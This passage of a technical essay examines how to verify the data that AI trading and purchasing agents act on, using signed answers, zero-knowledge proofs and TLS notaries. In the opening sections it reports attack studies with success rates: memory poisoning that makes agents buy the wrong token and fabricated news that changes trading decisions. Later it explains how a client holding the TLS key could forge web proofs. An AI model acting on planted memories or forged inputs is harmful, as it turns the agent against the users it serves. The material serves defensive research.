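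They also varied the agent's standing instructions. One version had no specific warnings about planted text, another warned the agent about risky content, and a third told it to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. For the trading tasks, attacks through memory succeeded at these rates:

| Model | No specific warning | Security warning | Confirmation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.6% | 93.6% | 54.4% |
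| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 74.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 78.7% | 63.6% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.9% | 56.9% | 35.9% |

The gap in success rates between attacks through memory and attacks through tool results was largest for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models. It resisted nearly all attacks through tool results, but attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time across all tasks and instructions. Patlan and colleagues attribute this to agents' trust in their own history. An agent is more likely to notice a suspicious request in a web page than the same request in memory, where it looks like something the agent has already dealt with.

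Some of the improvement the table shows for the confirmation rule came from the agent doing very little. With the rule, GPT-4o completed only 11 of the 78 trading tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 68 without it. Additional training worked better. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included planted memories, and the success rate of attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But they tested this only on single-step tasks.

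These models are all old by now, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The study also has a more basic limit as evidence about false data, because most of the planted memories were instructions, for example to buy a different token from the one the user had asked for. A few combined an instruction with a false fact, such as one that told the agent to vote for a certain proposal and added that somebody had already approved the vote.

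### Injected instructions and false facts

A policy check treats the two parts of that planted memory differently. P(a, c) is 1 if action *a* complies with the policy in context *c*, and 0 if it doesn't.

An injected instruction changes the action. Suppose an attacker's text gets the trading agent to try to send the order for 12.5 million dollars regardless of the cap. If the context is correct, then P(a, c) = 0, so the agent can't produce a proof and the order isn't executed.

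A false fact changes the context from *c* to some other context *c′*. The order is still for 12.5 million dollars, but the context now says 7.35 million:

P(a, c) = 0, but P(a, c′) = 1

The forbidden action now looks permitted, so the check lets it through.

In the voting example, a rule that allows only approved votes would stop the agent if the check read approvals from the organisation's own records. If the check read them from the agent's memory instead, the false approval would satisfy the rule.

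The distinction is not always clear. If the policy allows a harmful action, such as buying nine million dollars' worth of the wrong shares, a policy check does not stop an injected instruction to take it. An attacker can also inject an instruction to pass a false amount to the proving program, and the check then runs on that false amount.

Opaque, a project described in HackQuest's *ZK-Policy Engine for Trust-Minimized Web3 Agents Automation*, responds to the false-memory study by evaluating the policy outside the agent's context and requiring a cryptographic proof before a transaction runs. Its developers write that this "eliminates the attack surface". It should prevent a planted memory from changing the rules. But applying a rule about approved votes still requires data on which votes somebody has approved, and evaluating the rule outside the agent's context does not make that data true.

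Defences inside the agent can also miss false data, because most of them try to keep instructions separate from data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which an outsider's text passes for data that the agent has good reason to trust, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on the attacker's data. For instance, it might believe that a risk manager had approved an order when the client had written the approval. Under the best defences, at most 0.7% of attacks with injected instructions succeeded, compared with up to 50.0% of attacks with false data. Defences that track where each piece of data came from address this problem more directly.

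Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini that read market data and news about 15 American stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They added either an instruction or fabricated information to the news. Injected instructions changed the agent's decision 14% of the time, and fabricated information changed it 62% of the time. Without any added text, the decision never changed in 150 repeated runs. Two short, fabricated reports of scandals among a company's executives changed the decision for every stock, every time.

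A larger model gave little protection against fabricated facts, which still changed 93% of decisions with GPT-4o. GPT-5 did no better. The rates varied widely between stocks, from 34% to 87%, so the average of 62% shouldn't be taken as a constant. But the gap between the two kinds of attack is plausible, because an instruction to ignore the trading rules conflicts with the agent's task, while news of a chief executive's arrest is what the agent is supposed to react to. Wang and Saxena note that the agent breaks none of its own rules when it acts on such a report.

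Human traders and older software are also vulnerable to wrong data. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. AI agents may make such episodes more likely if thousands of them read the same news and react in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a 2026 review of fifteen trading systems built on language models, found that none had end-to-end validation.

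Checking a policy's inputs can also miss false news that the agent acts on. Suppose a fabricated report leads the agent to sell $9 million of shares. The order is within the cap, the amount in the proof is true, and an auditor who checked every input to the policy would find nothing wrong, because the policy never mentions the news and the news is therefore not part of its context. The firm could add a rule that the agent may sell on bad news only if two named agencies report it. The reports would then be part of the context, and somebody would have to verify them.

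One might hope to solve this by making agents reason better. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, distinguish *instruction integrity*, which means that every action traces back to an instruction from the real user, from *judgment integrity*, which concerns the agent's decisions. If *q* is the user's request, *d* the data the agent reads and *J* its decision, judgment integrity requires that

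J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every irrelevant addition δ to the data. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. If somebody adds a sentence that praises the paper, the verdict should stay the same. Qu and colleagues point out that restrictions on the agent's tool calls can't ensure this, because a flattering review needs no forbidden call.

But they count an addition as irrelevant only if it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. A false order amount does change that answer, since someone who reasoned perfectly but had only the figure of 7.35 million dollars to go on would also approve the order.

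## Can the source sign its answers?

A signature from the order system would stop the trading agent's side from passing off a $12.5 million order as one for $7.35 million. Cryptographers know how to build a signature check into a proof, and in October 2026 three of them showed that this works for any computation that relies on an outside source. But few services sign their individual answers, and the main agent protocols have no standard field for a signature.

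### Adding a signature to the proof

The statement that Gopalakrishna's gateway checks is that an amount *v* and a random number *r* match the commitment *C*, and that *v* does not exceed the cap. The order system is not part of the statement.

Suppose the order system has a private signing key and publishes the matching verification key, *vk*. When somebody asks it a question *q* at time *t*, it returns the answer with a signature σ that covers the question, the answer and the time together. The prover now has to show that it knows *v*, *r* and σ such that

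C = vG + rH

0 ≤ v ≤ cap

Verify(vk, (q, v, t), σ) = 1

*Verify* is the usual signature check and returns 1 if the signature is valid. The risk agent knows *C*, *vk*, *q*, *t* and the cap, and the witness is *v*, *r* and σ. The signature has to stay private too, because the risk agent could otherwise test amounts against it until one matched.

For the order worth $12.5 million, the order system signs 1,250,000,000 cents. The prover can't commit to that amount without exceeding the cap. If it commits to 735,000,000 cents instead, it meets the first two conditions but has no signature on the lower amount, and it can't feasibly forge one without the order system's private key.

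The signature has to cover the question because the order system signs answers about many orders. If it signed only an amount and a time, the prover could reuse the signature from another client's order for $7.35 million. The question should also state the unit, as in "total value of order 4711 in US cents", so that nobody can pass off a figure in dollars as cents.

The time matters because answers change. If the client ordered $7.35 million of shares in the morning and enlarged the order in the afternoon, the order system has signed two different answers to the same question, and both signatures remain valid. If the signed message includes the time, the risk agent can reject the morning's answer, but it still has to decide how old an answer it will accept.

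The risk agent must also set the verification key *vk* itself, because a prover that could choose the key could generate its own key pair and sign any amount.

A prover can still leave out data if the question is too narrow. Suppose an order has two parts, worth $7.35 million and $5.15 million, and the order system signs each separately. The prover could then present only one of the signed answers, making the order look smaller than it is. A signed answer about the total of all parts prevents this. But if the order system uses the wrong share price, it will sign the wrong amount whatever the question is.

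### Why the verifier can't always ask the source itself

Signatures would be unnecessary if the risk agent could query the order system directly, but it would then learn the amount. In other cases, a verifier cannot even ask the question without knowing the secret. For example, a company might want to convince a partner that its new drug molecule passes a laboratory's tests without revealing the molecule's structure. The partner could pay the laboratory to repeat the tests, but it would need a sample of the molecule, from which it could work out the structure.

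Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether a cleverer protocol could get around this. They modeled the source as a function that both prover and verifier can query but neither can work out alone, and proved that some computations that query such a function have no zero-knowledge proof.

Their proof uses a source whose answers are random bits, chosen once and then fixed. The bits form a table with *m* columns and 2ᵐ rows, and each row has a different string of *m* bits as its label. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's label. In the drug example, each label would describe one possible molecule, and the bits in its row would be its laboratory results, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail.

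Anyone who knows the label can check the claim by reading *m* entries. Without it, there is no good way to search, since each row is all zeros with a probability of only 1 in 2ᵐ. If *m* is 100, a billion billion queries would almost certainly find nothing. The chance that the whole table contains no such row is

(1 − 1/2ᵐ)^(2ᵐ)

which is about 37% when *m* is large. The claim is therefore false for more than a third of all tables, and a sound protocol has to reject it for nearly all of those.

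Now suppose that some protocol could verify the claim without giving away the label. A cheating prover could pick a row at random and run the honest prover's program, but feed it an altered table in which that row is all zeros. With *m* = 2 and row 10 as the chosen row, the tables might look like this:

| Row label | Real table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| 01 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
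| 10 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| 11 | 0 1 | 0 1 |

The real table has no all-zero row, so the verifier must reject. If the altered table were the real one, the claim would be true and the verifier would have to accept. The prover's program sends the same messages in both cases, and the tables differ only in row 10, so the verifier can tell the cases apart only by reading that row. To do that, it must know the label, which is the secret.

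The result holds even if the verifier can run for much longer than the computation it checks. It also holds under a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but not enough to recover a complete valid witness. A debate, in which a second AI system challenges the prover's claims, doesn't help. An opponent that has the secret can pass it to the verifier. If the opponent doesn't have it, the verifier could run the opponent's program itself, and the debate becomes an ordinary proof with one prover.

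This theorem is about the worst case. Real laboratory results are not independent random bits, and some checks that depend on outside data may well have private proofs without any signatures. But the theorem rules out a general method for producing such proofs, so a designer can't count on one.

### What signed answers make possible

The argument with the table no longer works if the source signs each entry, because the verifier can then check an entry without reading the table. Chiesa and colleagues define a signed source that answers a question *q* with

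(a, σ), where σ = Sign(sk, (q, a))

Here *a* is the answer and *sk* is the source's private key. The prover runs the computation and keeps a record of every question, answer and signature. It could convince the verifier by sending this record, but the questions may contain the secret, as they do in the table. Instead, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a witness and a record for which two things hold:

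- The computation, run on this witness, asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers.
- Every signature in the record is valid.

Checking these conditions doesn't require access to the source, so ordinary zero-knowledge proofs can handle them. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation that consults an outside source, assuming only that collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If the claim is false, at least one answer in the record must differ from the source's real answer, so the prover must have forged the source's signature on it.

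The condition on the questions also limits what a prover can leave out. If the program for the cap includes a question about each part of an order, the prover needs a signed answer about each part.

The verifier contacts the source only to get the source's verification key, and the verifier's work grows very slowly with the length of the computation. The protocol is not meant for immediate use. A cheating prover can pass a single run with probability up to about three quarters, so the prover and verifier have to repeat it. After 128 repetitions, the chance of cheating successfully every time is about one in 10¹⁶. Chiesa and colleagues kept the design simple to show that such a protocol is possible, and they expect newer proof systems to make it efficient.

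Their source signs only the question and the answer, without a time. This is enough in their model because the source is a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. An order system also needs the time, which can be part of the question, as in "the value of order 4711 at 14:05".

The theorem does not guarantee that the source is right. Chiesa and colleagues state that verifiers have to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep its key private. In the drug example, a laboratory that mixes up two samples, or takes a bribe, can sign a false result, and the proof will still verify. The signer also sees the questions, so the laboratory receives the molecule itself, even though the partner learns nothing about its structure. For a database, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could sign instead of a person or an organisation.

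### A working example on a test blockchain

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent that checks its source's signature inside a proof. The agent is a small neural network. In each numbered cycle, it takes in five numbers that describe its environment and produces an action. A program on the Solana blockchain's development network, where coins have no value, accepts the new state only with a valid proof.

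In an earlier version, the prover supplied the source's key as private data, and nobody checked whose key it was. The agent's operator could therefore make up the environment. The newer version has a *designated environment oracle*, whose public key goes on the blockchain when the agent is created. Each cycle then works as follows:

1. The oracle signs a message made up of a fixed prefix, the cycle number, a hash of the agent's previous action, the five numbers, and some flags. It uses Ed25519, a common signature scheme.
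2. The proving program checks this signature inside the proof, along with a limit on the size of each number. It makes the oracle's key and the cycle number public.
3. The program on the blockchain verifies the proof. It also checks that the key is the registered one and that the cycle number is one higher than the last.

The cycle number serves the same purpose as the time *t*. A message for cycle 41 is useless in cycle 42, so the operator can't replay a favourable one. But the number gives only the order of the messages, so the oracle could sign measurements that were already an hour old.

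The agent completed 168 cycles in this way without a rejection. Suzuki also submitted a proof that named an unregistered oracle, and the blockchain program rejected it. Suzuki does not report a separate test on the blockchain for a wrong cycle number.

Suzuki says the proof shows who signed the data and that nobody replayed it, but that it "is not a proof that x_t is truthful or benign", where *x_t* stands for the five numbers. The agent relies on a single oracle, and if the agent's operator also controlled the oracle's key, the operator could make up the environment just as before. Anyone who relies on the agent therefore has to find out who holds that key.

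### Where should the prover run?

Gopalakrishna proposes two arrangements for tying a committed amount to the system of record. In the preferred one, the prover runs beside the source, away from the trading agent, and the order system signs the commitment *C*. The commitment hides the amount, so the risk agent can check the signature directly, and the proof can remain a simple range proof.

In the other arrangement, the prover sits beside the agent. The order system sends the agent the amount with a signature over *v* and *r*, the two values that open the commitment. The agent can't change the amount without invalidating the signature, but it can see the amount and might leak it. The risk agent can't check this signature directly, because it would need *v* and *r*. The prover therefore has to check it inside the proof, which takes more work than comparing two numbers. The statement Gopalakrishna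 tested doesn't include this check.

Gopalakrishna writes that a company can put the prover beside the agent without changing the source system, but this is true only if the source already signs its answers in a suitable form. Putting the prover there is probably still the more realistic choice for outside sources. A firm can install a prover next to its own order system, but a stock exchange is unlikely to run one for every customer.

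In both arrangements, the agent must have no other way to carry out the action. If the trading venue also accepts orders without a proof, a compromised agent can skip the proof.

A source can also avoid zero-knowledge proofs by checking the rule itself. *Wallet State Attestation* (Borthwick, 2026) describes a service that reads the state of a cryptocurrency wallet and returns a signed yes or no on whether it meets a condition, such as holding enough money. The order system could likewise sign the statement that order 4711 is within the cap. This is simpler and also keeps the amount private. But the order system would have to apply every rule recipients care about, and they would have to trust it to do so correctly. If it signs the amount instead, provers can use that signature for many rules, including ones the order system's owner never sees.

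### Keys and who holds them

Most databases and web services protect the connection they send data over, but do not sign the data itself. Signing it would take little computation, but a company may still hesitate because a signed answer is evidence against the company if the answer is wrong.

Some systems that advertise message signing do not produce signatures that can convince a third party. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that screens an agent's tool calls, uses HMAC, in which the sender computes a code for each message with a secret key it shares with the recipient. The code protects messages between the two, but it doesn't prove to anyone else who sent a message, because the recipient could have computed the same code. A trading agent that shared such a key with the order system could put a valid code on any amount.

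The main danger with a private key is theft. A thief who copies the order system's key can sign any amount, and every proof that uses the signature will verify. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a format for signed receipts about factual claims and sets out the usual precautions. The issuer publishes its current keys at a known web address and replaces them on a schedule. Each receipt includes its issue and expiry times, and recipients must respect published lists of revoked keys.

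These precautions limit the damage from a stolen key but don't undo it. The thief can write any date into a message, so a signature that appears to be from last week may be from this morning. The verifier has to reject everything signed with that key, including answers the source itself signed, or find an independent record of when each signature first appeared. The proof also has to reveal which of the source's keys made the signature, as Suzuki's does. Otherwise the verifier couldn't exclude signatures made with the stolen key.

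A signature on one of Krausz's receipts also shows only that a particular system reached a verdict, not that the verdict is correct. Each receipt contains a verdict on a claim, such as "supported" or "refuted", with a level of confidence. A reference implementation scores only 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checking systems. Krausz does require issuers to name the dataset and version behind their confidence levels and to publish the scoring method, which helps recipients judge for themselves.

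### What agent protocols can carry

A signed answer also has to travel from the source to the prover, and the proof has to travel from there to the verifier. Several formats could carry them, but with large differences in what they support now:

| Format | Purpose | What it signs now | Room for a signed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data | Nothing in a tool's result | Yes, but no standard format |
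| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Connects agents to one another | An agent's description of itself, optionally | Yes, but no standard format |
| Verifiable Intent | Records what a user allows an agent to buy | The user's limits | Only in a proposed addition |
| Verifiable credentials | Let a holder show an issuer's statements to others | The issuer's statements | Yes |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Protect web requests and responses | Parts that the sender chooses | Yes |

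An MCP tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result contains content, optional structured data and an error flag. TinyFish, a company that writes about agent tools, points out that the call has no field for the policy that allowed it or for the state before the call. The announcement of MCP's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists several security changes. They concern authorization, meaning who may connect to what, and do not include signed results.

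Developers can work around this by putting a signed answer in the structured part of a result, which, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, can now hold any value in JSON (a common text format for data). An experimental extension can also become official through a formal process. But unless both sides have agreed on an extension, a client cannot be expected to look for a signature or to refuse a result that lacks one.

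*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes an outer layer for MCP that signs each message and protects against replay. This helps only if the right party signs. An MCP server often stands between the agent and the source, so its signature shows what the server sent, not what it received from the order system. If the server changed the amount, it would sign the changed amount. A reference implementation by vaaraio (2026), *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation (proposed shape)*, partly separates the two by grouping the fields of a signed tool call by who asserted them, with one group for what the agent's own planner declared.

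Version 1.0 of A2A supports signatures only on the Agent Card, a file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for developers, explains that signing a card and checking the signature are both optional. The signature can stop an attacker from redirecting the risk agent to a false order agent, but it does not cover the amount the real order agent later reports. That amount travels in a message, which could also carry a signature, since the Agentic AI Foundation lists structured data among the things a message can contain.

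A2A's method for signing cards would also be useful for signed answers. The same JSON data can be written in several ways, for example with the amount before or after the order number, and a signature on one version fails on another. A2A therefore puts the card into a single standard form before anyone signs or checks it. A proving program has to use the same form for answers, or it will reject validly signed ones.

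Payment mandates, by contrast, cover what the user wants but not the state of the world. In Verifiable Intent, which Msebenzi says Mastercard maintains, a user signs limits such as the permitted shops and the maximum amount. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, point out that an agent can hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. They propose that an outside party sign such facts, with that party's key fixed in the mandate when the user issues it, so the agent can't later switch to a source that gives a more favourable answer. Software that doesn't recognise the new condition has to reject the mandate, which is safer than ignoring the condition.

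Their proposal and those by Krausz and Sharif are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, which develops many internet standards. None of them is a standard. Borthwick and Msebenzi work for companies in this business, and Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers signed statements about wallets but not the rest of their proposal.

Verifiable credentials are closer to what the order system needs. In a format called SD-JWT, the issuer hashes each field separately with a random number and signs the hashes, and the holder decides which fields to reveal. The order system could issue a credential with an order's number, value and time, and the trading agent could reveal the number and time but hide the value. But the format can't prove that a hidden value is below the cap, so the agent would still need a zero-knowledge proof. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) applies the format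 to Agent Cards so that agents can reveal only some of their capabilities, but it doesn't apply the format to the data that agents act on.

HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF specification from 2024, match the repaired statement best because they let a web server sign a hash of its response (the answer) together with parts of the request (the question) and the time of signing. But the signature covers the whole response, so a zero-knowledge prover has to hash all of it inside the proof and then find the amount in the text, which takes a lot of computation for one number.

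Another Internet-Draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), defines fields for evidence that a particular AI model produced a particular output. Each entry contains a hash of the input, so nobody can swap it afterwards, but the fields don't include a signature from whoever supplied the input.

Gopalakrishna proposes carrying the proof in an attachment called zk-attach/v0, which fits into the parameters of an MCP tool call or into part of an A2A message. The attachment also contains the name and version of the rule, the details of the request and the commitment. It omits the private amount or replaces it with a reference. If a rule requires an attachment and none arrives, the receiving system refuses the action.

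Gopalakrishna tried this with a simulated trading venue over both MCP and A2A. The venue accepted a compliant order and refused one without an attachment. It also refused altered and replayed proofs, as the gateway had done before. Both protocols used the same gateway and log, so the attachment does not depend on the details of either. The attachment is still one developer's proposal, and each protocol would have to adopt it before strangers' agents could rely on it. The attachment in these tests also contained no signature from the order system, so a false commitment would still have passed.

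## Can web data be authenticated when the source does not sign it?

Few services sign their answers, but nearly all encrypt the connection that carries them. Developers have found ways to turn such a connection into a *web proof*, which is evidence for a third party that a website sent certain data. The website doesn't have to change anything. But someone other than the client has to take part in the connection while it is open, and anyone who later relies on the proof has to trust that this witness was honest.

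### Why an encrypted connection convinces only the two ends

Take the pump order again, and suppose that the company keeps its accounts with an online service. The order costs 9,600 euros, but the department has only 2,000 left. The agent logs in and asks for the remaining budget over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic. A TLS connection has two stages:

1. In the *handshake*, the client (here the agent) and the server agree on a secret key *k*. The server signs its part of the exchange, and a certificate links its signing key to the service's domain name. The agent therefore knows whose server it has reached.
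2. Both sides then use *k* to protect the data. The server encrypts its answer and adds a *tag*, a short code that depends on the encrypted answer and on *k*. If anyone without *k* alters the answer on the way, the tag no longer matches.

The server's signature covers only the handshake. For the budget, the server sends

c = Enc(k, "2,000") and t = Tag(k, c)

But the agent also has *k*, so it can later compute

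c′ = Enc(k, "12,000") and t′ = Tag(k, c′)

Both pairs pass the same check, and the supplier can't tell which one the server sent. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a record to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anybody could have edited.

Web data could be authenticated if TLS were changed so that servers also signed the data they send. Allen and colleagues mention one such proposal, TLS-N, but websites would have to upgrade to it, and signatures alone would not keep the data private.

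A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help authenticate the data if no third party took part in the agent's session with the server. The agent can prove that it knows a key and a record that fit together, but it can prove the same about a forged record. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise states that zero-knowledge proofs alone can't stop a client that controls the session keys from forging the server's responses.

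### Binding Agent ID: a web proof without a witness

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless specifies a web proof that the client produces alone. Its system ties an agent to its owner and program. It uses a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The system proves that the owner's face matches a stored template, that the agent's settings match a hash on a blockchain, and that the agent processed each turn of a conversation as its program prescribes.

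When the agent receives an answer from a website, the program inside the virtual machine makes four checks:

- The certificate is valid and belongs to the named server.
- The session key follows from the handshake.
- The answer decrypts under that key, and its tag matches.
- The decrypted answer matches a public hash.

The client supplies the recorded session and the session key *k* as private inputs. Lin and colleagues conclude that an attacker could not pass off a false answer without breaking TLS. This is true of an attacker who controls only the network, but their threat model also includes one who controls the computer the agent runs on and therefore has *k*. That attacker could complete a genuine handshake with the accounting service, encrypt "12,000" under *k* and compute a matching tag, and all four checks would pass. Adding a witness to the session would fix this without changing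 the rest of the design.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype using the existing RISC Zero virtual machine on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. Each turn of a conversation took 38 to 40 seconds to prove and less than a tenth of a second to verify. The proofs grew from 737 kilobytes after one turn to 1,236 after three, although according to the specification their size should stay constant. Lin and colleagues call the prototype complete, but in their evaluation they name no website that the agent contacted and report no separate time for the TLS checks. The evaluation is therefore evidence that the chain of proofs works, but it doesn't show that the web proofs work.

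### Sharing the key with a notary

A witness can prevent forgery by withholding part of the key until the client has committed to the server's answer. TLSNotary (2025) traces the idea to Dan Smidt's April 2013 post on a Bitcoin forum. The Ethereum Foundation now develops the resulting protocol, also called TLSNotary. DECO, a later academic design, lets a user prove a statement about private web data. In an example from Allen and colleagues, Alice proves to a lender that her credit score is above 700 without revealing the rest of her credit report.

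Both use *secure two-party computation*, which lets two parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing each other the inputs. The witness is called the *notary*. For the pump order, the procedure would be:

1. The agent connects to the accounting service. The agent and the notary carry out the client's side of the handshake together, and each ends up with a share of *k*. To the server, they look like one ordinary client.
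2. They encrypt the agent's request together. The notary doesn't see what is in it, so the agent's password stays private.
3. The encrypted answer *c* arrives. The agent cannot read it yet, because it has only its own share of the key. It commits to *c*.
4. The notary gives the agent the other share. The agent decrypts the answer and checks its tag.
5. The notary signs the commitments to the data and to the server's identity.
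6. The agent reveals the parts of the answer it wants to show, or proves a statement about them.

The protection comes from the order of steps 3 and 4. After step 4, the agent has all of *k* and could compute *c′* for 12,000 euros, but it has already committed to *c*.

The notary's signature then does the job that the source's own signature would have done. In simplified form, the agent has to show that

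Verify(vk, (S, t, C), σ) = 1

C is a commitment to the answer d

the remaining budget in d is B, and 9,600 ≤ B

Here *vk* is the notary's verification key, *S* the server, *t* the time and σ the notary's signature. Since the real answer contains 2,000, the agent can't produce the proof. TLSNotary's software proves that a hash matches part of the session's data. It doesn't handle the comparison with 9,600, but the agent can use the hash in a general-purpose proof system to do that. A conformance proof could use the hash in place of a commitment that the company made on its own.

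The notary learns little about the session. According to TLSNotary, it sees when the session took place, how long the messages were, how many round trips there were and which encryption method the two sides used. It doesn't learn which website the agent contacted. The agent later names the website to the supplier, and the supplier checks the website's certificate itself.

### Letting the notary relay the traffic

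Two-party computation is slow, and DECO also introduced a faster variant in which the notary passes the traffic between client and server. TLSNotary added it in 2026 under the name "proxy mode". TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent performs a normal handshake through the notary and gets the whole key. The notary forwards the encrypted packets and keeps a copy, but can't read them.
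2. Afterwards, the agent proves in zero knowledge that its keys come from this handshake. The last handshake message from each side contains a value that depends on the secret and on all the earlier messages, and the notary checks that this value is right.
3. The notary checks the tags on the server's packets, which links the data to the handshake.

Although the agent has *k*, it cannot replace *c* with *c′* because the notary has its own copy of *c*. Step 2 also prevents the agent from claiming a different key that might decrypt the same packets to something else.

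This only works if the notary's connection really leads to the accounting service. An attacker who manipulates internet routing or address lookups could redirect the connection to a fake server. TLS normally detects this because the fake server doesn't know the session key. But a dishonest client could let the real server complete the handshake and then give the key to the fake server, which would send the answer the client wants. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend the shared-key method when the stakes are high.

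Relaying also means that the website receives the connection from the notary's internet address, whereas with a shared key it comes from the client's. Many websites block addresses in data centres to keep out bots, so a notary hosted in one may be blocked. The notary could route its traffic through a home connection, but that adds another intermediary who could redirect it.

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compared the two methods in May on a 16-core computer with simulated networks. Each test used a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte response. The network speeds were the same as in TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026).

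| | Shared key | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects to the website | The client | The notary |
| Does the notary learn which website it is? | No | Yes |
| Does it depend on an honest network? | No | Yes, between notary and website |
| Time on cable (20 Mbit/s) | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Time on mobile 5G (30 Mbit/s) | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Time on fibre (100 Mbit/s) | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The shared-key method is slow mainly because the client has to upload about 30 megabytes of material for the two-party computation before the handshake starts. At 5 Mbit/s, this takes around 52 seconds. The method also needs about 40 rounds of messages between client and notary, so network delay slows it further. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, typical of a connection between continents, the shared-key method took 13.3 seconds and the relay took 6.2.

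Longer answers take more time with either method, because the client has to prove things about hidden text. If the whole answer can be revealed, the client can give the notary the server's encryption key after the session, and length then hardly affects the time. This would suit public data such as a share price, but not a private bank statement. TLSNotary released its first beta version in November 2026 with further performance improvements, so current times are probably shorter.

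Developers use both methods. Allen and colleagues report that zkPass, for example, relays traffic by default and falls back on a shared key for servers that don't support relaying. Others have given up notaries for speed. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) reports that Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks to trusted hardware, which cut the time they took from about thirty seconds to less than one.

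### Web proofs for agents

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses web proofs to check that whoever hosts an agent has not tampered with it. A host could replace the model or write the agent's output itself. Each agent therefore has a public identity document that lists the model and tools with their web addresses, the notary's key, and hashes of the programs that build the requests and extract the answers. When the agent calls a model or a tool, it produces a proof of the call that anyone can check against the document.

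Most of the measurements concern calls to language models. Grigor and colleagues used five models from three services: Anthropic, Mistral and RedPill, which provided GPT-4o. Each message consisted of a 500-byte request and a one-kilobyte answer. They used the shared-key method and compared it with calling the service directly:

| Model | Direct call | First call with a web proof | 32nd call with a web proof |
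|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

Grigor and colleagues put the running time at "typically" under three times the ordinary time in one place and roughly two to five times in another, but individual results range from 1.16 to 7.89 times. The ratio rises during a conversation because each request repeats everything said so far, and the notary's work depends on the amount of data. The ratios are highest for the small models because those models answer quickly, but the 32nd call takes about the same number of extra seconds for all five models.

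These figures also leave out the setup before the first message. Opening one long connection for six messages took about 9.8 seconds. Grigor and colleagues reduced this to about 1.5 seconds by opening a new connection for each message and preparing the next one while the model was still answering. With this change, the longest conversations had 32 messages instead of six.

The connection to the notary was much faster than most users' connections. The host and the notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves were in data centres, with a delay of about five milliseconds and a speed of about 5 Gbit/s. At that speed, 30 megabytes take about a twentieth of a second to upload, compared with twelve seconds over TLSNotary's simulated cable connection. An agent on a rented server could probably match the results in the table, but one on a laptop would be much slower.

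Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to make decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a web proof. The agent got its prices and prediction-market data through a relay on trusted hardware, which is faster than a web proof and adequate for public data. So VeriTrade's web proofs show which model made each decision, but the evidence for the market data depends on the hardware.

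Primus Labs' *Verifiable AI Agent Execution* proposes using web proofs for the inputs too. A policy might require an agent to query a certain price source before each trade, and the agent would attach a web proof of that query. A program would then check that the agent made all the required calls in the right order. Primus Labs, which promotes the technique, gives no measurements.

Some agents contact websites through a router, which chooses a provider and helps assemble the request. *TrustedARI* (2026) argues that existing web proofs are poorly suited to this arrangement. Some shared-key designs would have to reveal the unencrypted request to the router, and others can't combine text from several parties into one request. Proving statements about the entire request and answer would avoid these problems but add too much overhead to be practical. *TrustedARI* proposes an alternative, so it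 has reason to stress these problems, but any agent that relies on a router would run into them.

### What if the notary colludes with the client?

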